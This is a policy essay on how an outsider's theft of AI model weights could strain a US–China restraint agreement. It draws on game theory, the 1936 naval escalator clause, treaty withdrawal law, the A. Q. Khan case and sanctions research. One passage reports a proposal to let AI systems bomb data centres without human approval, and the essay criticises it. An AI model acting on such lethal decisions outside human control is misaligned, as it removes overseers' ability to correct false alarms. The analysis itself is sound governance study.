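Let p be the probability that the other signatory will keep restraining. At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 − 5L if the other signatory also restrains and 4 if it races, because the one that restrains gets 0 now and 1 in each later period. Racing immediately is worth 9 if the other restrains and 5 if it races. Restraint is better when p is at least 1/(7 − 5L).

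| Permanent loss from the theft (L) | Confidence needed in the other signatory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 67% |
| 1.2 | 100% |

Before a theft, a signatory can doubt its partner a great deal and still do best by restraining. After a theft with L = 1, it does best by restraining only if it thinks the partner is at least 50% likely to keep its word. A theft therefore raises the confidence each signatory needs while giving it a reason to lose confidence. If leaders feared racing enough to put the payoff for racing alone at 2, as in the stag hunt, the same theft would require only 20% confidence.

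Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter explain how outsiders exploit such doubts in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), a study of terrorism during peace talks. In their account, moderates on both sides want a deal, but neither side knows whether the other's leaders will honour it. Extremists who oppose the deal then carry out an attack. The attack may barely change the balance of power, but the victims' government must judge whether the other side's leaders could have stopped it. If it decides that they could have and chose not to, it abandons the deal.

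Kydd and Walter found that parties to civil war peace agreements between 1988 and 1998 carried out 60% of them when there was no terrorism between signing and implementation, and 25% when there was. The sample is small, and the figures probably overstate the effect of terrorism because extremists may choose to attack deals that are already shaky. Still, violence by outsiders coincided with failure often enough to take seriously the idea that outsiders can make a deal fail.

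According to Kydd and Walter, an attack does the most damage when the leaders on the other side look strong. If they are weak, an attack is little evidence of their intentions, because they couldn't have prevented it. They use this to explain why the bombings by the Palestinian group Hamas in early 1996 hurt the Oslo peace process so badly. Yasser Arafat had just won an election and seemed able to control the militants, so many Israelis concluded that he was unwilling to.

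By the same reasoning, better security at American laboratories makes a theft stronger evidence of government complicity. Suppose China thinks there is a 5% chance that the United States would secretly help a friendly state obtain American weights, and that a complicit United States would let a theft happen in half of all periods. If honest American laboratories lose their weights in 10% of periods, a theft raises China's estimate of the probability of complicity from 5% to 21%. If they lose their weights in only 1% of periods, a theft raises it to 72%.

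If China also expects a complicit United States to race, its confidence in American restraint is 79% after a theft from the leaky laboratories and 28% after a theft from the secure ones. With L = 1, China needs 50% confidence to keep restraining itself, so the agreement survives the first theft but not the second. Good security is still worth having, because it cuts the total chance of a theft from 12% to about 3.5% per period. But a signatory with excellent security will have trouble convincing anyone that it was robbed. In December 2026, the leading American laboratories were at about level 3 on RAND's scale, so hacking was a believable excuse.

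Suspicion will also be stronger if the thief is a signatory's ally. MIRI warns that signatories could secretly work with countries outside the agreement, for example by moving research to unmonitored places, and that this possibility alone undermines trust. An outsider that wants the agreement to collapse could exploit this suspicion by planting false evidence against a signatory. Some signatories might also have a motive to stage a theft as a pretext for lifting their own limits.

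Evidence about who did what may arrive slowly. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller examines how to discourage attacks on AI projects. A missile strike would be obvious, but cyberattacks and sabotage can stay hidden, which weakens any threat to punish them. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A joint investigation might change those beliefs, but only if its findings come out before somebody acts.

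Under Plan A, the signatories might have very little time. The plan would have the United States put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China put its own in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

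Forethought worries that a cheating government would copy its weights out of its data centres just before the centres were destroyed, so that it could rebuild with a head start. To the other government, a large unexplained transfer of weights could look the same whether a thief or the owner had made it. That government would have to risk either losing the race while it waited for proof or destroying an innocent country's data centres. Friedman similarly argues that Plan A's vulnerable data centres could tempt governments to strike first, or lead them to destroy the centres in a false alarm.

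Forethought is more worried that nobody would carry out the threat. Once one country has broken the deal, the other must choose between destroying data centres on both sides and keeping its own to join the race. Racing looks less damaging, and businesses would lobby hard for it. The punishment in the repeated game is more credible, because a signatory whose partner is already racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

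As one fix, Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but after a theft it would also take the decision away from people who might have recognised that there was no violation.

### How likely is a breakdown anyway?

Plan A's designers don't expect their deal to be very durable. In the plan's supplement on deal decline, one of them estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades badly within ten years. Friedman reports the figure as roughly 48%. The same designer estimates a 35% to 40% chance for the first five years, split about evenly between deals that dissolve and deals that survive but stop working properly.

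Together, these estimates put most of the risk near the start. A deal that survived its first five years would have only about a 20% chance of failing in the next five. The estimates are one person's judgement, with wide margins of error. They cover every cause of failure, from elections to quarrels over who gains, and don't include a separate figure for theft.

Signatories that expect the agreement to fail have less reason to protect it, so a smaller loss from theft could end it. A 50% chance of failure over ten years is about 6.7% a year if the risk is constant. Suppose each period is a year and failure leads to racing. The signatories must then multiply their discount factor of 0.8 by the 93.3% chance that the agreement lasts another year, which gives about 0.75. The largest permanent loss that restraint can survive falls from 1.2 to just under 1. A theft that causes a permanent loss of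 L = 1, which the signatories could barely tolerate before, would now end the agreement.

Friedman doubts that better monitoring would help much. Inspectors can establish whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and relative power change. He thinks China would want access to the technological frontier and that Washington would refuse. If the agreement is already worth little to one side, even a minor theft could remove that side's remaining reason to stay in it.

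But monitoring does more than Friedman allows, because it shortens the time a cheat can collect the payoff of 5. If signatories detected racing after six months instead of a year, the discount factor would be 0.89 per half-year instead of 0.8 per year. Leaving aside the background risk of failure, restraint could then survive an L of about 1.6 instead of 1.2. Detecting signatories' cheating sooner would therefore help an agreement survive a theft by an outsider, even if it did nothing to find the thief.

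The designers and some of their critics disagree, without much evidence on either side, about whether a complete halt would be more durable. The designer behind the estimates guesses that a halt would be more likely to fail, because better AI could help build the tools that keep a deal in place. One critic replies that "no new models" is a natural line for countries to agree on, and that scaling past it would weaken the deal.

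### Do weights that are easy to steal discourage racing?

Some AI governance researchers have argued that protecting weights too well could encourage racing. If anyone can steal the winner's model, the winner's lead won't last. Both sides then have less to gain by winning and less to fear from losing, so they have less reason to hurry.

Theft can also reassure a rival that would otherwise assume the worst. Suppose two countries have equally good AI, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Each spends more to be safe, sees the other doing the same, and spends more again. If each could examine the other's best model, both might stop increasing their spending. In a related argument in the collection, Kreps says the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals have. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable.

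The opposing argument is that companies build these models mainly to make money, and the risk of theft hasn't stopped them so far. A likely sequence is that a company builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research, a rival state steals it, and the company's government imposes strict security only after the theft. That government would then have a smaller lead and more reason to rush.

An example from the same debate shows how much lead time a theft could erase. Country X has a model that can do 90% of AI research and could reach superintelligence in about eight months at full speed. Its rival Y has a fifth of the compute and would need about 18 months, or 12 at the fastest, to build a similar model. If Y steals X's model, X has to worry that Y could reach superintelligence in as little as five months. Without the theft, X can count on at least 17 months, which it could use to make its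 AI safe and to negotiate with Y.

Stealing a model also differs from counting a rival's nuclear warheads because it gives the thief the capability itself. A country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more of them, but a better model might still add something, so the model's owner has more reason to keep developing.

The two sides of this dispute focus on different payoffs in the repeated game. If easy theft lowers the payoff for racing alone by D, because the cheat expects to lose its lead, and lowers the payoff for mutual restraint by L, as before, the required discount factor becomes (2 + L − D)/(4 − D). This is below the original 0.5, making the agreement easier to keep, only if D is more than twice L.

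Easy theft seems unlikely to support restraint between signatories when the thief is an outsider. Signatories that have stopped racing one another already have much of the benefit that easy theft might bring to rivals. Inspections can also reassure each signatory about the other's best model without giving anyone the weights. The argument for leaving weights easy to steal is stronger without an agreement, because rivals have no inspectors and must guess about each other's models, but it still depends on companies caring more about theft than they have so far.

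## Should the signatories resume development together?

If a theft tempts each signatory to race, the signatories could instead agree to resume development together. Full resumption would lift all the limits, while a measured rise would only raise them. Defensive resumption would keep the general limit but allow extra training for protective work, such as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

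### What resumption would buy

The case for full resumption is that the signatories have most of the chips, so they would soon be ahead again. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days, while a thief with 1,000 would need eight years. A better model might find vulnerabilities before the thief's copy could exploit them, and it would restore any military or commercial edge the signatories had lost.

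The same numbers are a reason to wait. A year of training on the thief's 1,000 chips would take less than four days on 100,000. As long as the signatories keep their chips, their skilled staff and a fair idea of what the thief is doing, they can put off the decision. Waiting has risks, though. The MIRI draft bans much AI research, so after a few years the old teams would be out of practice. And if the thief built AI that improves itself, the signatories might notice too late for their extra chips to help.

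Whether a lead is worth having depends on what the signatories fear. For a government that shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence, resuming development adds several large, fast projects to the thief's small, slow one. A government that mainly fears a hostile state with better cyberweapons will value the lead much more. The two governments could therefore disagree about resuming development even if they agreed on every fact about the theft.

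A measured rise in the compute limit would aim only to match the thief. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a limit that rises in steps as the signatories meet agreed conditions, such as progress in safety research. After a theft, the signatories would take the same steps for the opposite reason, because the world had become more dangerous.

How far the signatories would have to raise the training cap depends on the thief's hardware. In a year, 100 H100s could give the stolen model about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, and 1,000 could give it 1.3 × 10^25. To match a thief with 1,000, the signatories would have to raise the MIRI draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP about 130-fold. If they overestimate the thief's chips tenfold, the new cap will be ten times too high, and nervous governments will probably favor the high estimate. The signatories may not need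 to match the thief's training, since they can run far more copies of the model they already have.

Defensive resumption needs the least new training. The signatories could start searching for vulnerabilities with their existing models on the day of the theft. The MIRI draft also permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it doesn't advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues suggest that the agreement's technical body could examine the data for new training runs for signs of dangerous purposes, such as automating AI research. Inspectors could check a defensive project in the same way.

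The signatories would find some projects easier to check than others. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities is also good at exploiting them, and the training data for both purposes would look similar. Vaccine design is easier to separate from general AI progress, though it also has military uses.

The signatories could reduce suspicion by doing the sensitive work in one joint project while the ordinary limits still applied to everyone else. Finke considers such a global project as a possible condition for relaxing an agreement, but warns that it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any single signatory. Setting one up within weeks of a theft seems unrealistic unless the signatories had already built most of it.

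A promise to resume development together could also help before any theft happens. A government may refuse to sign if it fears that an outsider will overtake it while the agreement holds it back, and the promise limits how much it could lose that way.

AI companies have attached similar conditions to their promises. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company decides for itself when a rival's behaviour justifies such a change, but signatories to a restraint agreement would have to persuade one another. There is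 one well-documented case of governments trying to do that.

### The escalator clause of 1936

On 25 March 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. Japan had accepted the earlier naval treaties but stayed out of this one, so the drafters had to plan for the possibility that a country outside the treaty would build bigger ships.

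They agreed on an automatic increase for guns but not for tonnage. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose. The historian Matthew Wright, writing for the website Navy General Board, notes that the parties had to negotiate the later increase in tonnage, although even authoritative books attribute it to the automatic rule.

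The rise in calibre helped some parties more than others. Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan's answer was due, so it built three more ships with 14-inch guns. The United States was on a later schedule and could fit the bigger guns.

Article 25, the escalator clause, covered tonnage. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, each party could depart from them as far as it thought its national security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, each was free to go ahead, subject to anything they had agreed in the meantime.

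The clause was tested in 1938. On 5 February, the British, American and French ambassadors in Tokyo delivered notes asking about Japan's naval building plans (newspaper report, *TEXT OF NOTES*). A week later Japan declined to give the information or any assurances, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1938). Japanese naval circles said that a country with a weaker navy could not do without secrecy, according to *NAVY STRENGTH*, a press report from that April.

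The three governments therefore had their suspicion and Japan's refusal, but no proof. Hull (1938), the American Secretary of State, admitted in a telegram to London on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He thought Article 26, which dealt with other changes of circumstances, would be legally safer, although it freed a party only from its declared building programme for the current year. He then gave way and suggested writing in the notice under Article 25 that Japan's refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports they had received.

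Britain and the United States gave notice of the naval increase at the end of March. British Official Wireless' *NAVAL EXPANSION* reported that *The Times* saw a "bare possibility" that the three months' breathing space would make the increase unnecessary. Japan could have used that time to open its plans to inspection. A thief of model weights can't back down in the same way, because it can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

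The negotiations that followed were mostly among friendly governments. The United States at first wanted no new limit. At a meeting on 12 April, which Kennedy, the American ambassador, reported to Washington, the French said that having no limit would encourage other European navies to build and might affect smaller ships too. The British, who also had naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union to maintain, argued that even a high limit was better than none. This largely persuaded the Americans. In May, Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest figure the United States could accept and agreed to keep the 16-inch gun limit. When the British pressed for a lower figure, Hull told the ambassador to offer them either 45,000 tons or complete freedom for everyone.

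The three countries signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons on 30 June, just as the three months ran out. Duff Cooper, the minister for the navy, told the Commons that Britain had wanted a lower limit and would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day (Hansard). Britain held back partly because its home dockyards could not take a ship as wide as it expected a 45,000-ton design to be.

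Britain and the United States were right to suspect Japan, but their estimates were far too low. They believed that the new Japanese battleships would displace at least 43,000 tons. The first, the *Yamato*, had been under construction since November 1937 and displaced more than 60,000. The new limit was based more on what the Americans wanted to build and what the British would accept than on knowledge of the Japanese ships. Signatories trying to match a thief's secret training would have the same difficulty knowing what they had to match.

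The treaty stayed in force after the increase, but not for long. Italy accepted the new limit in December 1938, according to the official record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Britain suspended the treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it went to war with Germany, in a notice that the US State Department (1939) passed on to the other parties. France did the same a week later, citing the treaty's war clause in a note published in the US State Department's records. On 2 October, Hull announced that the United States, though neutral, was suspending its obligations because several other parties had done so. The treaty would otherwise have run until the end of 1942.

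Raising the limits jointly kept three parties inside the agreement for another 14 months after an outsider had exceeded them. This is modest evidence for resuming together, because the parties were already friendly and war came before the new limit had faced much strain. Battleships also took years to build, which left time for three months of talks. And larger battleships posed no risk of escaping their owners' control, as more capable AI systems might.

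The drafters themselves wrote in Article 29 that none of the treaty's provisions should be a precedent for any future treaty.

### Leaving alone

A signatory that can't get the others to agree to a joint rise may want to leave. Both the MIRI draft and Finke's proposal would allow withdrawal when extraordinary events have put a country's supreme interests at risk, as many arms control treaties do. The United States relied on such a clause in 2002 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union. George W. Bush's reasons included the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states, none of which were parties to the treaty. A signatory that left an AI agreement because of a thief would be making much the same argument.

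Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them, and help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. After it leaves, the other states may still use force against any project to build superintelligence on its territory. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they readily found in past treaties. They want the conditions because one country leaving to race could lead others to do the same.

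Such an exit is useless to a country worried about a thief, because the country would spend a year giving up the chips it wanted to use and then face the thief with fewer than before. Its government would either push to change the agreement from within or break it.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. The figure is based on a scenario in which an outsider that has been well behind has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If signatories could leave after the same delay, they could resume development in time to stay ahead. This notice period is relatively short, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke assumes that signatories can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's build-up. If no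 outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

That derivation doesn't apply to theft, because Finke's outsider has to build a data centre before it can train anything, while a thief may already have enough chips to improve the stolen model. The table shows how much further training a thief could do while a signatory waited, assuming the same chip speed as before.

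| Wait before a signatory is free | FLOP on 1,000 chips | FLOP on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Three months (1936 naval treaty) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Four months (Finke) | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Twelve months (Scher and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

If the stolen model needed another 10^24 FLOP to become dangerous, a thief with 1,000 chips would get it there within a month, before any ordinary notice period for withdrawal ended. Cutting the notice period to a few days would let signatories respond in time. But it would also let a signatory that had secretly prepared to race leave almost without warning, which would make signatories a greater threat to one another than most thieves are.

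A joint decision can be much faster than withdrawal. Under the MIRI draft, amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council reaches consensus, so if the United States and China agreed, they could raise a limit within days of a theft. The draft has no clause about theft, so they would have to work out their response at the time.

### Fundamental change of circumstances

A government might argue that the theft had released it from the agreement without a notice period. International law allows this argument, but it is hard to win. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A state can rely on it only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations it still has to perform.

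Finke thinks one likely way to meet these conditions is for an outsider to gain a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. That seems right for the condition about the essential basis of consent, because few governments would agree to stop at a limit if they expected someone else to pass it.

The rest of the test is harder to meet. After a theft, a signatory must still stay below the same limit and admit the same inspectors. Restraint has become more burdensome or more frightening, but a court could easily find that the obligations themselves had not changed. Weight theft is also a foreseen risk, since Scher and colleagues already require strong security against it. Adding a clause on theft to the agreement would weaken the argument further.

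Courts have applied the doctrine strictly. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube. The court held that the stability of treaties requires limiting the plea to exceptional cases. Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change that resulted from its own breach, so a signatory whose weights were stolen because it ignored the agreement's security rules could not cite the theft as grounds for leaving.

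No judge would rule in time, so the doctrine matters more for whether other governments would accept a withdrawal. Many parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still don't recognise the withdrawal North Korea announced in 2003 as valid, but North Korea built its weapons anyway. A signatory with a plausible legal case might keep some of the other governments' trust and be able to return later, but the law would not stop a determined government from leaving.

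### Vetoes, pretexts and new targets

If the signatories fully resumed development after every theft, anyone able to steal the weights could end the agreement by doing so once, including an outsider that wanted it to fail or a company that hated the limits. This seems a decisive objection to making full resumption the standard response.

But many thieves would not want the signatories to resume. A state that steals a frontier model to catch up wants its rivals to stay paused, because the model loses value as they advance. The prospect of the signatories resuming together could therefore deter that kind of thief, but encourage the kind that wants chaos. The 1938 press reports offer a weak parallel. Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and said that Japan would have to build bigger ships if America built its larger ones. Japan was already building bigger ships, so the threat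 is poor evidence that escalation caused more escalation, but the regret may have been real.

A signatory could also stage a theft, or invent one, to get the limits lifted. Conversely, Finke points out that if an agreement relaxed its limits only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever conditions would relax an agreement, regardless of the conditions' purpose.

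The events of 1938 show how easily a real threat can also be a convenient one. Wright describes how the US Navy was sketching fast battleships of just over 49,000 tons by early that year, before anyone had invoked the escalator clause. Japan's secrecy gave Washington a lawful reason to build ships that its navy already wanted. Nobody staged the threat, but the party asking for the exception stood to gain from it and, by its own account, lacked convincing evidence.

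A smaller response makes staging a theft less attractive. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a successful hoax that ended all limits and lose 10 if the others found it out. It would expect to gain from the hoax if the chance of discovery were below 50%. If a successful hoax would only raise the limits slightly and temporarily, for a gain of 2, and the loss stayed at 10, a 17% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. The numbers are invented, but signatories whose investigators are unlikely to detect a hoax should probably choose modest responses.

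The signatories could reduce the gain further by denying the victim any advantage. A higher compute limit would most help a country with idle chips, just as the 45,000-ton limit most helped the country with the biggest docks. If all the signatories shared the extra training in a joint project, the country that reported the theft would gain no ground on the others. Requiring every major signatory to accept the evidence before the limit rises would also help, although a signatory that preferred the old limit could then block the response to a real theft.

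Another objection is that new models could be stolen too. The thief has already got into at least one laboratory, and if the signatories train a better model behind the same defences, the thief may take that as well. If each new generation of models had a 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one more theft over five generations would be 41%. A single new model in one well-guarded place carries much less risk, and the signatories can reduce it further by finding out how the thief got in before they start training. That might take weeks or months, which is a problem if they are resuming development in order to move quickly.

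Raising the limit jointly, temporarily and only up to a cap would address much of this. The cap limits how much extra development a theft or a hoax can trigger, and acting jointly keeps the signatories from overtaking one another. Making the rise temporary is difficult because signatories can lower the limit again after six months, but they will still have the models they trained under the higher one and whatever they learned. They would have to lock those models away or restrict them to defensive work, and trust one another to keep those restrictions in place.

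The 1936 treaty had three rules for how long departures from its limits could last. Departures under the escalator clause lasted for the rest of the treaty, even if the outsider gave up its large ships. Those under the general clause for changed circumstances lasted only for the current year's building programme. The war clause let parties suspend their obligations but required them to meet when the fighting stopped and set a date for resuming them. For a theft, the annual version looks best, because supporters of a higher limit would have to argue for it again each year, whereas a rise that lasts until someone objects will probably become permanent.

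On balance, defensive work with existing models is the safest first step, and it needs little or no change to the agreement. A small joint increase in capabilities makes sense if the signatories have good evidence that the thief has enough chips to improve its copy substantially. Full resumption is hard to justify while the signatories have far more chips than the thief, since they could still resume fully later.

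### If the agreement breaks down anyway

Resuming development together might fail, and signatories that no longer trusted one another might go back to racing. Plan A proposes slowing that race by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each country could destroy the other's.

The locations are meant to make a war over the chips unlikely. The United States could not defend data centres in Mongolia against China, but it could destroy them as it left, so China would gain nothing by seizing them. The same would hold for Chinese data centres in Canada. The plan's designers worry that if the sites were farther from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one side might successfully defend its own, or neither might destroy its data centres. Then all the computing power built during the slowdown would be available for the race.

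Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in what the designers call cold storage, safe from the mutual destruction. The reserves would be much smaller than the stocks they replaced, and their proportions would reflect the balance of power before the deal. According to Forethought, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in Plan A's 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%, while the reserves are split 80%, 8% and 12%. If the deal broke down, the United States would go from having less than twice China's compute to having ten times as much.

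The aim is that no signatory should lose by having joined. China would still lose a great deal compared with its position the day before, although it would keep the algorithms that companies had published in the meantime. It would have more reason than the United States to keep the deal alive. An American government that regretted the deal might see a theft as a chance to regain its old advantage, which is another reason to worry about pretexts.

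Forethought points out that besides dealing with the reserves, the two countries would need to destroy chip factories and much of their robotic industry, because otherwise either could quickly rebuild.

Mutual destruction of data centres makes things worse when the thief is an outsider, because the thief's chips are untouched. Suppose the signatories have 10 million chips, keep 1% of them in reserve and face a thief with 10,000. Destroying the rest would reduce their advantage from 1,000 chips for each of the thief's to ten. Mutual destruction is a suitable response when a signatory is caught cheating, but when an outsider has stolen a model, the signatories need to keep each other's chips running while they work out what happened.

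The two governments would have to decide within days whether they were looking at a theft or a breach of the agreement, and Plan A gives them no agreed way to do it. A critic of the AI Futures Project complains in the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan goes into detail about making compute visible and about the threat of destruction, but includes no real decision procedures.

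## Can sanctions and chip controls punish the thief?

Once the signatories agree who took the model, they can impose sanctions on the thief, such as trade bans and frozen bank accounts, or stop selling it AI chips. They might want to make the thief give up the model, limit how much it can use it, or deter future thefts. Sanctions can't undo the copying, but they are worth imposing if they keep chips away from the thief or deter others.

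### A. Q. Khan and the stolen centrifuge designs

The nearest historical case is that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In May 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium in centrifuges. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. That autumn his employer had him translate German documents on Urenco's newest centrifuge. He went home in December 1975 with designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was an outsider in the sense used here.

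Pakistan needed more than the stolen centrifuge designs to build a bomb. Khan's agents had to buy steel tubes, vacuum valves and electrical equipment from European companies, often legally, because export rules covered whole centrifuges better than their parts. Most accounts say Pakistan could build a weapon by the mid or late 1980s, about a decade after the theft.

American sanctions came and went during that decade. President Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979, under a 1976 law against countries that acquired enrichment technology without international safeguards. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington then needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed a six-year waiver, and the Reagan administration put together $3.2 billion in aid. From 1985 the Pressler Amendment required the president to certify every year that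 Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until October 1990. Then, 20 months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify and most aid stopped again.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998, two weeks after India tested again. The United States added new sanctions, started easing them within months, and waived most of what remained in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help with another war in Afghanistan.

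It is hard to tell from this case whether steady sanctions would have worked, because the United States lifted them in the years when Pakistan got its bomb. The case does suggest that the penalty will depend on how much the punishing state needs the thief for other things.

Khan also sold what he had stolen. His network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran from about 1987, and later to North Korea and Libya. All three belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the dealings began, so a theft by an outsider helped members cheat. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

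The treaty survived all this. China and France joined in 1992, the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and Brazil joined in September 1998, four months after Pakistan's tests. Only North Korea announced its withdrawal. It did so in January 2003, during a dispute that began when the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, so Khan's sales probably contributed.

An AI agreement may not hold up as well. Pakistan needed ten years to build its bomb, while a thief can use stolen weights at once. The five nuclear powers in the treaty also kept their own arsenals, so Pakistan's bomb took away little of their advantage. Pakistan's main rival, India, was outside the treaty. Signatories to an AI halt, by contrast, would have frozen their own models at the level the thief had just reached.

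### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They scored sanctions from 1914 to 2000 from 1 to 4 on how far the outcome matched what the sanctioning country wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed to it. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, which requires at least a 3 on both scales.

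| Aim of the sanctions | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of government, or more democracy | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening a country's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a military campaign | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Robert Pape reached a far lower figure in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He reviewed an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the successes, or about 4% of all cases. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the other 35. In eight, the target never made the concession. Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions, and three were impossible to judge.

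Much of the gap arises because the two sides asked different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, perhaps alongside threats, bribes or troops. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force, so he counted a success only if no other explanation was as good. The higher figure is somewhat encouraging for signatories that plan to combine sanctions with other measures, but Pape's is more relevant to those hoping that sanctions will let them avoid harder decisions.

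Both counts mostly cover attempts to make a government change course after it has acted. They leave out governments that never misbehaved because they feared sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller found that since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible, sanctions had deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear programmes, but had failed to stop programmes already under way. The countries that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, which is why the sanctions that were imposed look so ineffective.

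If Miller is right, sanctions are much better suited to deterring theft than their record suggests, at least against thieves that trade a lot with the signatories. But a thief also has to expect to be caught and punished. Suppose a stolen model is worth $2 billion to a state, which sees a 50% chance that anyone will trace the theft to it and a 40% chance that the signatories will then impose sanctions and keep them in place. The sanctions would have to cost the state more than $10 billion to deter it. If it saw an 80% chance that the signatories would follow through, the threshold would fall to $5 billion. These numbers are invented, but after Pakistan's waivers a thief could reasonably assume that the chance of follow-through is low. Negotiators have tried to raise that chance by making sanctions return automatically.

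### North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. The Council tightened them after further tests, and by the end of 2017 it had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and capped the country's imports of refined fuel at 500,000 barrels a year. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by 86% in 2018.

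These are about as heavy as sanctions get, and they hurt North Korea. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle his main nuclear site if the United States lifted most of the recent sanctions. The talks collapsed, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads by January 2025.

North Korea is a poor model for making an outsider stop, although MIRI names it and Iran as good historical examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology against its wishes.

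North Korea is also a plausible thief. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, so its hackers are capable. It is already under so many sanctions that threatening a few more would do little to deter it. Enforcement also depends on its neighbours. China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's legal trade, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. An AI agreement that includes China would have more influence over North Korea than Washington has alone, if Beijing were willing to use it.

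### The American response to distillation

In 2026, the United States had to decide how to punish foreign companies for copying American models by distillation. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

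The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns. He promised that the administration would share information with American companies and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message.

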